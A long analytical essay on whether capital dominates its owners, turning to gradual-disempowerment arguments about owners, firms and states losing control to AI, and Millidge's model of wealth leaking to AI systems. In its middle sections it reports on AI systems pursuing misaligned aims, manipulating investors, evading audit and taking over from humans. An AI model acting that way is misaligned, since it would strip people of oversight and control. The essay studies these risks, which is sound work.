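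The philosopher Vrousalis, in *The Capitalist Cage* (2020), argues that capitalists, rather than the market, do the dominating. He divides structural domination into three parts: a dominator, the person dominated, and a "regulator" that keeps the arrangement in place. Suppose somebody pushes women, and only women, into pits, and a man who finds one of them demands an extortionate price for pulling her out. The man is the dominator, even though he pushed nobody, and the pusher is the regulator. Under capitalism, the regulator is the state and the norms of the market.

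Regulators also limit what dominators can do, but Vrousalis denies that this makes them unfree. A prison guard has to follow the prison's rules but is not a prisoner. So people who say the market dominates capitalists confuse the conditions that make domination possible with the people who dominate.

Vrousalis also shows how a group could dominate without acting together, which would answer Cordelli's point that investors have no joint procedure. He imagines a prison with 990 prisoners and 10 guards. A few prisoners squeeze through gaps in their cells and become guards, but there is room for only a few, and the guards stay at about 1% of the total without anyone planning it. Because each guard protects her own position, the prisoners stay locked up without the guards ever needing to meet.

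Vrousalis describes prisoners who become guards but no guards who become prisoners. In Marx's market, the equivalent of a guard becoming a prisoner happens constantly, because capitalists who fail have to look for work. If a lenient guard could end up in a cell, every guard would have a strong reason to be harsh. It would then be misleading to say that the guards ran the prison, though they would still have power over the prisoners. Mau and Vrousalis can therefore both be right about a workshop owner, who has power over her worker but little say in how she uses it.

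The choice of words matters more for the remedy. Suppose the worker in the old-method workshop became its owner. Before any rival doubled its output, he would have kept 6 shillings a day, the old wage plus the old surplus. At a price of tenpence an article, he would keep 4 shillings. No boss is taking anything from him, but his income has fallen by a third and he has to switch methods like everyone else. Giving workers the firms would end class domination but not domination by competition.

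Vrousalis's reply borrows from a scheme by the political theorist Joseph Carens. Firms would still compete for profit, but taxes would equalise people's incomes afterwards. The worker-owner could then learn from the price of tenpence that his method wasted labour, without his living being threatened. Vrousalis calls this the allocative role of markets, as opposed to their role in determining who gets what. If he is right, competition oppresses people only because their livelihoods depend on winning.

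Cordelli would want more than that, because citizens would still have no joint say over investment, and their society would still develop in ways they had not chosen. Cordelli calls this condition alienation, and illustrates it with a computer that makes all the major decisions in a person's life, such as which career to follow. The computer is trustworthy, its reasons are open to inspection, and it decides well. Cordelli thinks something is still wrong, because the person can't see her life as her own work or as an expression of what she cares about. In the same way, citizens in a capitalist economy, including the owners of capital, can't see their society as their own work or as an expression of what they care about.

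This gives a clear sense in which a rich owner could lose something even if her investments did well and nobody dominated her. The loss doesn't depend on wage labour either, since Cordelli thinks people would be just as alienated in a capitalism where labour produced no value. But Cordelli expects alienated people to feel powerless and detached, whereas Marx and Engels said that owners feel at ease and strengthened. Either many owners are less alienated than other people, or they are more alienated than they feel. Cordelli's example of the computer can't show which is true.

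### The owner who can sell up

A workshop owner today might see what was coming and sell her workshop for £3 million. If she put the money into government bonds paying 4%, she would receive £120,000 a year. She would have no competitors to undercut her and no employer to dismiss her. It sounds strained to say that capital dominates someone in her position.

One reply is that Marx was writing about the role, not the person. Whoever bought the workshop now has to match rivals' prices, so capital still rules the capitalist, even though the capitalist is now someone else. This is a fair account of what Marx meant by personification, but most of the objection still holds, because an owner who can leave the role and live comfortably can escape capital's rule.

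Not every owner can sell up and leave. She has to find a buyer before the losses show up in the accounts, and after two years of losing money she may have nothing left to sell except used equipment. Owners also can't all leave together, because each of them needs somebody to sell to. *The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom* (1983), by the philosopher G. A. Cohen, similarly argues that a few workers can escape by setting up in business, but that this doesn't free the rest. It would be inconsistent to accept that argument for workers and ignore it for owners. However, owners who can't get out still give orders rather than take them, as workers in the same position do.

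Selling up may also leave the former owner worse off than it first seems. She lives on her interest while others reinvest theirs, so her share of wealth shrinks even if her income never falls, just as the heir who spent half the income from a fortune fell far behind the one who spent a tenth. This need not bother her if all she wants is a comfortable life. But if she wants to keep her influence, or to outbid other rich people for land, she has to keep her capital growing as fast as theirs, which puts her under the same pressure again.

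A worker's situation differs from an owner's in what she stands to lose. The introduction to an interview with Mau, *Capitalism Makes Everyone Bend to Its Will, Rich and Poor Alike*, describes economic power over everyone, including capitalists, but explains its hold on people with Mau's phrase "the worker wants to live". Workers are subject to capital because they need food and shelter, while most owners are subject to it because they want to remain owners, or to remain as rich as other owners. An owner who loses everything has to look for a job, as workers already do.

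So capital does not dominate a rich owner in the way that it dominates her employees. While she stays in business, competition forces many of her decisions. She can escape by selling in time, but she then gives up even the small influence she had. The workshop's new owner will replace the workers if its rivals do, whatever the seller would have preferred.

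## The case that owners, managers and states lose control to AI

Competition could push Marx's workshop owner to change her methods, but a person still had to decide how to change them. An AI system could take over that decision. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the long version of the position paper introduced earlier, argues that AI could take over so many such decisions that people, including those now in charge, permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state.

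### Why institutions serve people at all

The argument starts from the observation that economies, governments and cultures mostly give people what they want, though far from perfectly. Shops stock food that people like, and governments run schools. Kulveit and colleagues call such institutions "aligned" with human interests, but they don't think this alignment is automatic.

People keep institutions aligned partly through deliberate choices, such as how they vote and what they buy, and partly because institutions need their work and judgement. Suppose a government wants to close every rural hospital. Voters can punish it at the next election, but before that it needs civil servants to draft the order and managers to carry it out, and any of them may refuse, delay or call a newspaper. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence is easy to underrate because no society has ever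 been without it.

AI could remove the need for human workers. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved to work that machines couldn't do, much of which involved thinking. If AI can do the thinking too, it is not obvious what work people would move to next. Their deliberate choices would also have less influence. For example, people who earn no wages have less to spend, so shops have less reason to stock what they like.

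Institutions already reward some harmful behaviour, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to follow those incentives more effectively than people do. For example, a lender might earn more from customers who misunderstand their loans. Some of its staff will feel uneasy about this and explain the terms properly, even if the lender earns less. Software that writes loan offers to maximise profit would leave the terms confusing whenever that earned more.

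In this argument, the economy, culture and the state influence one another, so people who lose influence over one find it harder to keep it over the others. If all three drift away from human interests together, people could become unable to command resources or affect what happens to them, and in the worst case unable to feed themselves. Kulveit and colleagues would count this as an existential catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

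*preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether institutions respond to people today as much as Kulveit and colleagues assume. If they respond less, the safeguards are already weaker too, because people can correct an institution only while it responds to them. This doesn't defeat Kulveit and colleagues' argument, since institutions that respond poorly can still get worse. But if governments and markets now respond mainly to the rich, owners have the most influence to lose.

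The argument for gradual disempowerment also depends on AI continuing to improve until it is better than people at nearly everything institutions now rely on them for. This improvement doesn't have to come in a sudden leap, but it does have to continue. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for their shared assumption that technological progress will be uninterrupted. If AI stalled when firms could automate their invoices but still needed people to judge which customers to trust, those people would keep their bargaining power.

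### Earlier versions of the argument

*What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, describes a similar process. It distinguishes goals that are easy to measure from goals that aren't. A campaign can try hundreds of ways to persuade Bob to vote for Alice and keep whichever works best, but it can't use this method to help him work out whether Alice would create the society he wants, because no quick test would show that it had succeeded. Christiano also contrasts reducing reported crimes with preventing crime, and increasing one's wealth on paper with increasing one's effective control over resources.

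AI makes trial and error much more powerful, so Christiano expects society to keep getting better at reaching measurable goals while progress on other goals falls behind. People really would get richer for a while, and well-informed observers could disagree about whether anything was wrong. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper" and contrasts it with a sudden breakdown in which AI systems that seek influence stop cooperating.

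In his 2021 post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch argues that such a process could reach the same result no matter who carried out each step. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant, which gets there even though different people may lead at different times and someone may wander off and have to catch up. In one of his stories, AI replaces managers before engineers, and in another it replaces engineers first. In a third, banks and regulators try to keep up, but countries with looser rules attract the automated companies and boom, so stricter countries loosen their rules or fall behind. All three stories end with human extinction. Making one AI system safe or shutting down one company would change the details of the story, but not necessarily the ending.

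*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) revised the story and called its central feature a "production web". Automated companies in materials, construction, utilities and freight trade with factories whose robots can build almost anything. Eventually these companies can supply one another without outside help. Living standards rise at first, and most people who lose their jobs receive generous severance pay, sometimes enough to retire on. But auditors can't follow what the companies are doing, and by the time everybody agrees that the companies are causing harm, people depend on them for basic needs. The companies then use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

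In this story, competition encourages automation in two ways. A company works faster when AI makes its internal decisions, and automated companies prefer to trade with each other because they reply faster. So a company that keeps its human staff has higher costs and may also lose trading partners.

The story is less clear about why the companies would stop serving their shareholders. In Critch's 2021 version, each company aims roughly to maximise production. In the later version, each company's software has learned by imitating business leaders to pursue a mixture of profit, size, market share and social status. Either way, the software has the wrong aims, so the production web is partly about misaligned AI. David Duvenaud, one of the six researchers behind *Gradual Disempowerment*, argued in an interview with Robert Wiblin that ordinary competition would create a race to the bottom even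 if your own AI were perfectly aligned with you.

Critch and Russell's real-world example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted in a way that wiped more than $1 trillion off US shares within minutes. The crash shows that automated systems can cause harm nobody intended. It is much weaker evidence that people would be unable to stop them, since people intervened in this case and reversed the damage.

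### Handing over one firm

Suppose a company employs 300 people to make and sell office furniture, and its clerks start using AI to prepare quotes. At first, each clerk checks what the AI produces. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will probably have to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI working alone. A clerk who accepts every suggestion may stop using her own judgement, such as about whether a nervous customer needs forty chairs. But if she is faster than a careful clerk who works without AI, the company has a reason to prefer her. Without AI, the company would pay more for each quote and answer customers later. It could still stop using AI for quotes fairly cheaply, because most people can learn to write one in a few weeks.

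Replacing managers is harder to undo. The software already has access to every order, so it starts to recommend production schedules and then gives the staff their instructions directly. In the production web story, managers replace themselves when they find that the software can do their jobs. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a similar progression, in which AI first writes emails and eventually runs whole departments and supply chains that no person could manage.

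A furniture company whose managers checked every decision its AI made would lose most of the speed it had paid for. Its suppliers' AI systems might also settle contracts in seconds and offer their best terms to customers who could reply as quickly. If the company replaced its managers with AI and later regretted it, it could hire new ones, but they would have to learn the business from scratch. Fewer experienced candidates would be available, because other companies would also have stopped training managers.

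The chief executive decides which products to develop and which factories to close. If she overrules an AI system ten times in a year and eight of those decisions lose money, she still has the right to keep overruling it, but the board has a good reason to replace her with somebody who won't. Kulveit and colleagues expect this pressure to reach even decisions about investment, because companies that insist on strict human oversight will be at a disadvantage.

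Christiano's distinction helps explain why the chief executive would find it hard to defend herself. Her eight losses appear in the accounts, but what she was trying to protect, such as the goodwill of a town that depends on one of the factories, may not be recorded anywhere. The board could quickly restore her authority, but it would have to accept lower profits than the company's rivals for as long as she kept making the same choices.

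The directors could try to keep control by meeting every Monday to discuss each large decision with the system before it acts. But if a rival's directors meet only once a month and let their system act in between, the rival might sign up three hotel chains while the furniture company waits for its next meeting. The directors would then switch to monthly meetings, and later to quarterly ones. Every board in the industry might prefer that they all met weekly, but a board that does so alone will lose business.

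The system in this example could be completely loyal. It might even warn the directors that it will understand their wishes less well if they meet less often. The example gives some support to Duvenaud's claim that alignment isn't enough, but the loss is smaller than in the production web story because the system still pursues the aims the directors gave it. They lose only some of their chances to correct it or change their minds. The company would turn against its owners only if those aims were wrong, or had become so out of date that they might as well be wrong.

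The directors could legally take back control by cancelling the software contract tomorrow, but they would probably have to replace the software with a similar system, since nobody there could run the company any more. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this dependence to relying on a power grid, which people could switch off only with enormous harm. The comparison fits an economy better than a single company. Customers could buy desks elsewhere if the furniture maker closed, but people might not be able to buy food if every automated company stopped.

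Critch and Russell describe a loss of control that reaches the board, whose members are "concerned and overwhelmed", but they don't discuss whether it reaches the shareholders. Most shareholders have few decisions to hand over to AI, because they already take little part in running companies. They do have to judge whether the directors are doing a good job, though, and they could come to rely on AI for that too. A shareholder who read the accounts herself might not understand the business well enough to dispute anyone's assessment of it.

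Christiano expects investors to own increasingly profitable companies and to try to use the profits to change the world. He expects their advisers to eventually manipulate them into believing they have succeeded. This is plausible for an owner who pays for malaria prevention in a country she never visits, because she depends on other people's reports. It is less plausible if she buys a house, which she can inspect herself. As long as she can sell her shares and spend the money, she has kept something valuable, even if she has no influence over the company.

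### Rich owners without influence

Kulveit and colleagues accept that people who lose their influence over the economy could be richer than they are today, partly because they own capital. The loss would then be only relative, so the paper doesn't claim that owners will become poor whenever they lose control.

People could become richer and less influential at the same time. Suppose households spend £80 of every £100 in an economy and firms invest the other £20. If household spending then doubles while the whole economy grows to sixteen times its original size, households' share of all spending falls from 80% to 10%. A company choosing between making chairs and making parts for data centres would then give much more weight to what other companies wanted.

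Yet people may own those other companies. If owners still chose what their companies invested in, they would have more influence over the economy than they do today, because investment would be 90% of all spending. Owners lose influence only if they have also handed those choices to AI. So the claim that owners lose influence along with everyone else depends on delegation going as far in most of the economy as it did at the furniture company.

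Absolute disempowerment would require more to go wrong. AI-run companies might use so much land and energy that many people could no longer afford food or heating. An owner whose dividends rose as fast as food and heating prices could still afford both. She would be ruined only if her dividends stopped or fell far behind prices, or if her legal title became worthless. Beren Millidge, whose work Kulveit and colleagues cite, argues that owning capital will not prevent people from losing power.

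### A state that no longer needs its citizens

A government depends on its citizens partly because it taxes their wages and spending. Suppose it spends £100 billion a year and raises £60 billion of this from taxes on wages and on what wage earners buy. If workers stopped paying, the government would soon be in serious trouble. Now suppose automation reduces that £60 billion to £5 billion, and taxes on AI companies make up the difference. The government could then ignore workers who refused to pay, but it would have to listen carefully to the AI companies.

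Kulveit and colleagues compare this situation with that of rentier states, such as those that live on oil revenue. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) applies the same comparison to governments that tax AI capital instead of workers. It recommends taxing AI before governments lose their incentive to look after people.

A government could limit automation so that it keeps depending on workers, but it would probably then have a smaller economy than its rivals and less money for defence. Duvenaud calls liberal democracy a historical "aberration" that arose because states needed educated, free citizens to compete. If he is right, a state that could compete without such citizens would have much less reason to remain a democracy. It could still share its revenue with them, but it would be hard to make itself need them again.

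Oil states suggest that the result doesn't have to be poverty. Qatar's citizens pay no income tax and receive free health care, but they have little say in who governs them, which is close to relative disempowerment. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so good institutions can survive a large income from resources. But the Norwegian government still needs most of its citizens to work, unlike a fully automated state.

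The comparison with oil states is less useful for showing that everybody loses control. The rulers of these states have kept their power, and many have become extremely rich. Oil revenue may explain how citizens lose influence over a government, but not how ministers and generals would. They would lose influence only if they handed over their own decisions, as the furniture company's managers did.

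Officials could first let AI process benefit claims, then let it draft regulations and decide how to apply them. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the law might become too complicated for people to understand. Even a minister who wanted to change it would then need AI to explain what the change would do. In *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, Sahoo (2026) imagines a country that still holds elections but whose representatives only ratify what the algorithms recommend. Governments in this scenario keep responding to visible emergencies, such as an industry's collapse, but neglect the slow loss of human participation, which no single emergency reveals.

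If a government refused to delegate to AI, citizens would wait longer for decisions, and voters rarely reward delays. Officials could take the work back while enough of them still knew how to do it. Sahoo expects that knowledge to fade, because people's slowness leads governments to rely more on AI, which gives people less practice and makes them less able to resist. A minister might then be free to reject any recommendation but have nobody who could prepare an alternative.

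A government with robot troops would no longer depend on soldiers' willingness to obey, but military decisions may be the most dangerous to take back from AI. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a country without military AI would be no match for one that had it, so governments could feel unable to give it up. A rival might also attack while a government was returning those decisions to humans. Christiano imagines military leaders one day giving an order and finding that it has no effect.

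*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control could decline in steps too small to notice until people have already given up their authority. It suggests tracking the decline over long periods and finding tasks where people still think better than AI, so that armed forces can keep assigning those tasks to people. The second suggestion helps only as long as such tasks exist.

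Whether a country's leaders lose power also depends on whom its AI obeys. If it obeys the president personally, the president becomes more powerful and everybody else loses influence. If it serves the state as an institution and works out for itself what the state needs, even the president may do little more than sign its proposals. The AI could be aligned in either case, so using aligned AI doesn't guarantee that a country's leaders keep power.

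*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* doubts that leaders would lose power to well-aligned AI, and points out that only a few dominant states, such as the US and China, and a few leading AI companies are involved. If their leaders did lose power, competition between the states would be the most likely cause. A president who insisted on understanding every military decision might lose a war to one who didn't. But rivalry would put much less pressure on states to automate their pension offices. Leaders might therefore lose control of the armed forces while keeping a great deal of influence over life at home, at least until a war.

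### When the safeguards fail together

People often use one institution to correct another. If companies pollute a river, voters can demand a law against it, and if the government ignores them, newspapers and campaigners can embarrass it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could weaken these safeguards at once, leaving none strong enough to repair the others.

Suppose the furniture company's dismissed workers campaign for a law requiring human managers. They have less money for the campaign than they had when they were employed. The government they lobby gets most of its revenue from automated companies, which oppose the law. The public may hear about the campaign mainly through AI systems that choose or write the news. The workers might overcome any one of these obstacles, but they face all of them at once.

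*Memetic Capture* (2026) gives culture the most important role, because people's values affect how they govern both the economy and the state. If AI distorted those values, people would choose worse politicians, who would regulate the economy badly and let AI spread further, which would distort people's values even more. The paper cites social media as evidence that this process has begun, arguing that recommendation algorithms have radicalised political debate and changed election results. Researchers disagree about how large these effects have been, and campaigners have used the same platforms to demand stricter rules for the companies that run them.

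The connections between the economy, culture and the state could also help people recover influence. A government could tax AI companies heavily and give the money to its citizens, who could then pay for newspapers, campaigns and products they liked. Better-informed voters might then make the government do more. Disempowerment would become permanent only if people lost influence over all three at roughly the same time, or lost it in each faster than the others could restore it.

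### Putting a number on influence

The argument would be easier to test if researchers could measure how much influence people have. Kulveit and colleagues sketch how wages might change but don't formally model the loss of influence. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* concludes that gradual disempowerment still needs a formal framework that clearly defines it, even if the framework covers only military systems.

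*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* offers shorthand that such a framework could use. The number H measures how much influence people have, from 0 for no meaningful influence to 1 for a great deal. A second number, Q, is low when people are likely to lose their influence permanently. A country under emergency rule might have a low H but a high Q if the emergency powers expired after a month. When the last experienced managers retired at the furniture company, H might still have been high because the directors were meeting every week, but Q would have started to fall.

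Anyone using these numbers would first have to decide which kinds of influence matter, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* acknowledges. The paper also says that H leaves open how influence is distributed among people. H could be the same in a world where a dozen owners decided everything as in one where everybody had a modest say. Showing whether owners had lost influence along with everyone else or taken it from them would require a separate value for owners.

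## Whether owners keep their share of the wealth

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that if people owned every factory, mine and data centre when AI took over most of the work, they would not keep owning everything. Even if AI improves gradually and nobody takes anything by force, Millidge expects people's share of all wealth to shrink towards zero, although most of them may end up richer than anyone is today.

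Millidge compares humanity to the landed aristocracy. Before the Industrial Revolution, landowners held most of the capital and controlled the government. Factories and railways needed enormous investment, so landowners looked well placed to dominate the new economy too. Yet within a century or two they had become minor players.

### Why owning everything at the start may not be enough

In a farming economy, capital mostly meant land. Industry created new kinds of capital, which often earned more and could expand in ways an estate could not. A mill owner who started with a small loan could reinvest his profits until he was richer than the local lord. Millidge expects AI to create new kinds of capital too, including computing power, AI systems and things nobody can foresee. Owning today's capital gives people no automatic claim to any of it. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*,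 an essay on wealth after advanced AI, gives two recent examples: the computing revolution failed to enrich IBM, and the internet failed to enrich Yahoo.

An investor who can't tell which companies will win could buy a small part of all of them, and according to the essay, index funds are probably the safest choice. Millidge replies that these funds hold mostly large, established companies, while much of the growth in a technological revolution comes from new ones. Suppose a fund owns 1% of every listed company. Over ten years, the listed companies double in value from £100 trillion to £200 trillion, and new private companies grow from nothing to £200 trillion. The fund has doubled its money, but its share of the total value of all companies has fallen to 0.5%. It could buy shares in the new companies once they were listed, but only at full price, so it would not get its old share back. Some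 new companies barely need outside investors because they can fund their growth from profits.

The same essay describes an opposite prediction, from a writer who blogs as No Set Gauge. If AI also takes over the work of starting companies, and everyone has equally good AI investment advice, everyone will earn the same return and keep the share of wealth they had when the change began. In the essay's example, investments grow a thousandfold in a year. Someone with $25,000 in savings would then have $25 million, but someone who started with $1 billion would have $1 trillion and still be 40,000 times as rich. Whether this prediction or Millidge's is right depends largely on who starts the new companies. People hold shares from the first day if their own AI systems start the companies, but have to buy in later if AI systems start them independently.

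Millidge's third point is that owners rarely charge for all the value others get from using their property. Suppose a field earns a farmer £100 a year beyond what his family needs to live. Every landlord knows roughly what a field produces, and the farmer has nowhere else to go, so the landlord can charge nearly the full £100. A mill owner then arrives who could make £1,000 a year on the same field. The landlord understands farming but not cotton, and his neighbours also have fields to let, so the mill owner pays £120 and keeps £880. Millidge calls this loss to the landlord value leakage. To stop it, owners would have to act as a single monopolist and charge each customer the most that customer would pay, which is impossible when nobody knows what a new business will earn. AI systems that rented computing power from people could build up savings in the same way and reinvest them.

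But a shareholder is in a better position than a landlord. A landlord agrees a rent in advance, while shareholders are entitled to whatever is left after a company has paid its bills, including profits that nobody expected. If people owned all the shares in the mill, the £880 would be theirs. Leakage therefore requires AI systems to hold some of the shares, or to withhold profits from the people who do. Founders can often demand a large shareholding today because, as Millidge points out, good founders are rarer than investors. But AI systems can be copied, so AI founders might be plentiful and capital scarce. Investors could then demand much better terms than landlords did.

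### How fast the share would shrink

The last of these points is that even a small leak adds up, because whoever receives the money can invest it too. A simple model shows how quickly this would happen. Let H be the wealth that people hold and W be all wealth, including any that AI systems hold. All wealth grows at a rate g each year, and a fraction l of the growth on human wealth leaks to AI systems. After a year, W has become W(1 + g), but H has become only H(1 + g − gl). The human share, H divided by W, has therefore been multiplied by

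1 − gl/(1 + g).

For example, if people start with £100, growth is 30% a year and half of that growth leaks, there will be £130 after a year and people will hold £115 of it. Their share will have fallen from 100% to about 88%. If growth and leakage stay the same, the share halves in under six years. The table shows how many years halving takes in other cases.

| Leakage | 3% growth a year | 30% growth a year | 100% growth a year |
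|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of growth | 2,380 | 300 | 138 |
| 10% of growth | 238 | 30 | 14 |
| 50% of growth | 47 | 5.7 | 2.4 |

In Millidge's simpler illustration, 1% of value leaks in each round and the owners' share falls by 1% each time. In the model, the share falls by the full 1% only when growth is so fast that the wealth people had at the start of the year hardly matters. When growth is slower, most of the wealth at the end of a year was already there at the start, and none of that has leaked.

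A leak of 1% is therefore less alarming than Millidge's illustration suggests. Three hundred years of 30% growth would make the economy about 10^34 times as large, which seems implausible. The Sun gives off only about 20 trillion times as much energy as people now use. If wealth grew in line with energy use and stopped growing when people and AI were using all the Sun's output, it could grow 30% a year for about 117 years. With a 1% leak, people would hold 76% of all wealth by then. With a 10% leak they would hold less than 7%, and with a 50% leak less than a millionth.

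So the size of the leak matters a great deal. Millidge guesses that existing owners capture less than half of the value created in today's economy, which would put the leak above 50%. But that figure includes wealth that goes to other people. When a student starts a company and becomes a billionaire, older fortunes make up a smaller share of the total, but humanity's share does not change.

The model makes three assumptions that could each change the result. The first is that nobody spends anything. Human spending alone can't give AI systems a share of wealth, but it can increase a share they already have. Suppose AI systems hold 10% of all wealth, nothing more leaks to them, and everyone earns 30% a year, but people spend a third of their income while AI systems reinvest all of theirs. The AI systems would own half of all wealth after about 27 years. The second assumption is that people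 and AI systems earn equal returns. If AI systems were better investors, their share would grow faster. The third is that AI systems can hold wealth.

### Can an AI system own anything?

The law currently treats AI systems as property and does not let them own any. This may not stop wealth from passing to them, because the law already lets companies own property even though they aren't people. Delaware requires a corporation's directors to be human, but its proposed trial scheme would give AI agents legal entities that could own property. Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise organisations that make their decisions through software.

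The "A-corp" proposed in *How to Count AIs* would go further. It could own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. AI systems would run it, but identifiable people would have to own it, and changes of owner would take effect only once publicly recorded. However rich A-corps became, people would legally own all of them, so on paper the human share of wealth would stay at 100%.

People might be able to use much less than they legally own. The owner of an A-corp would first give an AI manager a secure digital key, which would let it spend the company's money and sign contracts on the company's behalf. The owner could still take out all the money as dividends and close the company. But if the company was doing well, *How to Count AIs* suggests that the owner might prefer to pay the AI a "salary", meaning permission to use some of the assets for its own goals. Suppose an A-corp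 earns £3 million a year and the owner lets its manager use £300,000 of this for its own projects. If the manager buys computers, the owner legally owns them but has agreed not to take or use them. In effect, the owner has given up the use of a tenth of the company's earnings.

The proposal relies on competition to produce A-corps with consistent goals, because an A-corp that let untrustworthy AI systems spend its money would eventually run out of it. *How to Count AIs* predicts that these would be roughly the goals of the senior AI managers, which may differ from the owner's. Competition might even favour managers who keep dividends low, because an A-corp that reinvests its profits grows faster than one that pays them out. The owner's main protection would be the right to close the company, but the more profitable the company became, the more money the owner would lose by closing it.

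AI systems could also control money without any legal arrangement, as the ownerless newsletter software would if it kept collecting subscriptions. *How to Count AIs* argues that the market probably would not prevent this, since some buyers and sellers prefer not to know whom they are dealing with. It proposes a law requiring AI systems to register before they do significant business, and requiring companies to check that they have. Registration would also make AI-run companies easier to tax. The tax could return some of the wealth to people, though not necessarily to the owners who lost it.

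Even a complete ban on AIs owning property would protect only humanity's share of wealth as a whole. Today's shareholders could still be overtaken by human founders, as landowners were by industrialists.

### What happened to the landed aristocracy

Sweden's nobility is a good test of Millidge's comparison because it admitted few new members after the 1790s. A group that keeps admitting rich newcomers can appear to keep its wealth while its old families lose theirs. In *Aristocratic Wealth and Inequality in a Changing Society*, Bengtsson, Missiaia and colleagues (2019) used more than 200 inventories of dead nobles' property for each of four years between 1750 and 1900. They found that nobles, who were less than 0.5% of the population, held 29% of private wealth in 1750 and 5% in 1900.

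At that rate, the nobles' share halved about every 59 years. In the model, their leakage was about 60% if Swedish wealth grew by 2% a year, and about 40% if it grew by 3%. These figures include whatever the nobles spent, so they overstate leakage in Millidge's sense. Nobles also became a smaller part of the population, so the average noble's wealth fell less steeply, from 60 times the average person's to 19 times. Still, Millidge's guess that about half of the growth goes to newcomers is at least plausible for an old elite during industrialisation. In Paris, where nobles also tended to gather, their share of private wealth fell from 30% in 1847 to 15% in 1911.

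The Swedish evidence fits Millidge's explanation less well. *The Wealth of the Richest* (2017), an earlier and more detailed version of the study, shows that the nobles who held on to the old kind of capital did best. Between 1750 and 1900, farmland and other rural property rose from 37% to 69% of the wealth of the high nobility, the counts and barons. Untitled nobles instead moved into loans and investments such as shares, which rose from 23% to 53% of their wealth. Yet the high nobility went from about three times as rich as the untitled nobles to about five times.

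Farmland did well because a growing population needed food and nobody could make much more land. Between 1850 and 1900, its price rose about ten times as much, in percentage terms, as consumer prices. The untitled nobles may not have had much choice, since few could buy a large estate. But their experience suggests some owners could do well in an AI economy without finding the next great company. They would need to own something AI needed and could not produce, such as land with a good supply of energy.

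Some nobles also fared much better than others. By 1900, about 40% of the nobles in the sample were poorer than the average Swede, up from roughly 10% in 1750. Yet the eight richest people in the 1900 sample were all nobles, although the sample heavily overrepresented nobles by design. A family could therefore stay at the top while the nobility as a whole lost most of its share of the wealth.

Britain's landowners started from an even stronger position. In 1874, 363 of them held 24% of England's farmland. In *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy* (1990), the historian David Cannadine describes them as a class in decline from the late 1870s, when a long agricultural depression was pushing down rents. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022) tested this view using all the available records of what hereditary peers left when they died. The peers' average wealth did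 not fall during the depression, even relative to other people's, and serious decline began only with the Second World War. By the 1980s their fortunes had returned to Victorian levels after inflation, but not relative to other people's, because Britain had grown much richer.

These fortunes are hard to measure. W. D. Rubinstein, a historian of Britain's very rich, seldom corrected for inflation, although a millionaire in 1950 was much poorer than one in 1850. Between the wars, governments gave peerages to businessmen who were far richer than the old landed peers, which hid the decline that had already begun in the old peers' fortunes. Rich families have also hidden money from the tax authorities, for example in trusts. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth* cites an estimate that hidden wealth explains 20% to 32% of the apparent fall in the fortunes of the richest Britons up to 1992.

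The business peers also lost ground, and eventually they were no richer than the old landed families. This suggests that the cause was not a weakness specific to landowners, and *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth* puts more weight on politics and taxes after the war. The top rate of inheritance tax doubled to 40% in 1920 and had reached 80% by 1950. Over the twentieth century, the share of wealth held by the richest 1% of Britons fell from about 70% to below 20%. British peers seem to have lost more wealth through legislation than through the gradual market losses that Millidge describes.

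If people keep their votes, they could tax wealth held by AI systems as heavily as voters once taxed dukes. Millidge expects human political power to last longer than human economic power. But those voters had work and military service to bargain with, and people in a fully automated economy might not.

### The heirs are still rich

Some readers of Millidge's essay objected that the descendants of European nobles are still very rich on average. Researchers reported in The Conversation that British peers' average wealth at death, in today's money, fell from more than £20 million in the early twentieth century to about £5 million. That is still far more than most people have. *The Wealth of the Richest* also cites research showing that Swedes with noble surnames are still more likely than others to hold elite positions and have high incomes.

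Millidge can accept all of this, because the argument is about shares of wealth and Millidge expects owners who invest well to become much richer in absolute terms. A family's advantage can also take a long time to fade. At the rate wealth passed down in England between 1858 and 2012, a family a hundred times as rich as average would be only two or three times as rich as average five generations later, which would leave its descendants comfortable but not politically dominant.

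Looking only at families who are still prominent overstates how often the rich stay rich, because it leaves out families that lost everything in a revolution. But *The Wealth of the Richest* cites research suggesting that most French noble families kept the bulk of their wealth through the Revolution, while a minority suffered severe losses.

The aristocracy's history is therefore fairly reassuring for an owner who mainly wants a secure income, but much less so for one who wants to keep her influence.

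### AI that works for its owners

Another reply to Millidge is that the aristocrats' problem was that they had to rely on people with their own interests. Suppose they had owned 60% of the land, and 60% of all engineers, mill owners and workers had cared only about making them richer. These people would have built factories for the aristocrats and handed over the profits. The aristocrats' advisers would have known what a field was worth to a cotton mill, so the aristocrats would not have rented it out for £120. They might then have kept close to 60% of the new economy.

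Well-aligned AI could put its owners in this position. An aligned system could find promising new companies for its owner, or start them in her name. It would keep nothing for itself, so the leakage in the model would be close to zero. On this view, people could keep most of the capital even if some independent AI systems were free to compete, as long as nobody used violence.

The reply requires aligned AI to be competitive with independent AI, though not equally good. Suppose independent AI systems start with 1% of all wealth and grow it by 30% a year. If people's wealth grows by 28% because their AI systems stop to consult them, the independent systems will need almost 300 years to catch up. If it grows by only 20%, they will need about 57 years. People would therefore stay dominant for a long time only if alignment slowed growth slightly.

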